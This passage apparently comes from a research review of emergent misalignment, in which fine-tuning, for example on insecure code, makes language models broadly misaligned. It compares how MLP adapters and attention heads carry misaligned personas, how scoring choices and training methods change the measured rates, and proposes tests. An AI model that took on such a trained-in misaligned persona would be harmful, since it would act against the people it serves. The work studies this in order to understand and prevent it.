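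Their results are compatible with those of Soligo and colleagues because a component can mediate a behaviour without storing the change that causes it. If an adapter in an MLP adds a vector to the residual stream, every later attention head receives a changed input. A head's output can then differ from the original model's even if its own weights are the same, and replacing that output removes part of the misalignment. This reverses the earlier case, in which adapters on attention had most of their effect through unchanged MLPs.

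The heads' own weights may also have changed in these models, and Haseeb and Tahir say that patching can't identify which weight updates are responsible. Repeating their test on a model whose only adapter is in an MLP would rule out changes to the heads' weights, so any effect of replacing heads would have to come from changes in the signals they receive.

### How stable is emergent misalignment?

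Measured rates of misalignment depend partly on scoring choices unrelated to attention or MLPs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the rates can shift substantially when a different AI judge or threshold is used to score the same answers. Soligo and colleagues counted a misaligned answer if its coherence score was above 50, while Haseeb and Tahir required at least 70, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

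The training method can matter more than the threshold. In Qwen2.5-32B, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* found that low-rank adapters trained on insecure code made the model broadly misaligned, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. The adapters moved the model's activations towards the misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. What a rank-1 adapter learns may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of full fine-tuning.

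Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little further training quickly makes misaligned models behave well again. When Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for response length, most of this rapid recovery disappeared. These findings don't undermine the comparison with random heads, which used the same judge and models throughout, but they are a reason to repeat it with other data and training methods.

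### Does a persona have to pass through attention?

If a prompt begins with "You are an evil assistant", those words can only influence the answer through attention, because they come before the answer and an MLP can't look at other positions. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses at every position, so a trained-in trait shouldn't need to pass through attention. For example, an adapter in an MLP can add the same vector at each token of the answer, without any attention head copying it from the prompt.

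The first half of the argument follows from the architecture, and the experiments with prompted personas fit it well. It also makes some of Izawa and colleagues' results less surprising. They computed their vectors by comparing prompts, so some attention heads had to carry the difference. The argument doesn't predict that so few heads would matter so much, which is the new finding. It also doesn't imply that MLPs are unimportant, since they can process the persona description before attention moves it and turn it into words afterwards.

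Changing MLPs alone can also produce these behaviours. One MLP adapter was enough to make a model misaligned, and Deng and colleagues made a model extraverted by changing its MLP neurons at every token, without a description of the trait in the prompt for attention to retrieve. They may have succeeded with MLPs where Izawa and colleagues did not partly because they changed thousands of neurons across many layers at once, while Izawa and colleagues steered the output of one MLP at a time.

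But a trained-in trait can still pass through attention, and in Haseeb and Tahir's models much of it did. One likely reason is that later attention heads respond to the vector that fine-tuning adds. Another is that attention can carry information from what the model has already written, such as a cruel sentence, into the next sentence, as it would from a prompt.

An experiment by Soligo and colleagues fits this second explanation. In a model with a single adapter, removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's vector b reduced misalignment by 30 percent, compared with 76 percent when the direction was removed from the whole stream at the same layer. Training had changed only the adapter, so the rest of the stream at that layer came from the original weights processing the question and the answer so far. Some of the misalignment may therefore have come from what the model had already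 written.

The distinction between prompted and trained-in traits is also less clear for storage than for mediation. A model can only play an evil assistant if it learned in training how such a character talks. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) reports that models already contain groups of weights specialised for different personas, which researchers can isolate without adding new weights. Prompting and fine-tuning might therefore activate the same stored character.

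A direct test would give one model the same trait once through a prompt and once through fine-tuning, then replace the outputs of the same attention heads and MLP layers with neutral ones in both cases. If the heads only copy persona information from the prompt, replacing their outputs should remove the prompted trait and leave the fine-tuned one mostly intact. If replacing them weakens both, the heads probably help express the trait wherever it comes from.
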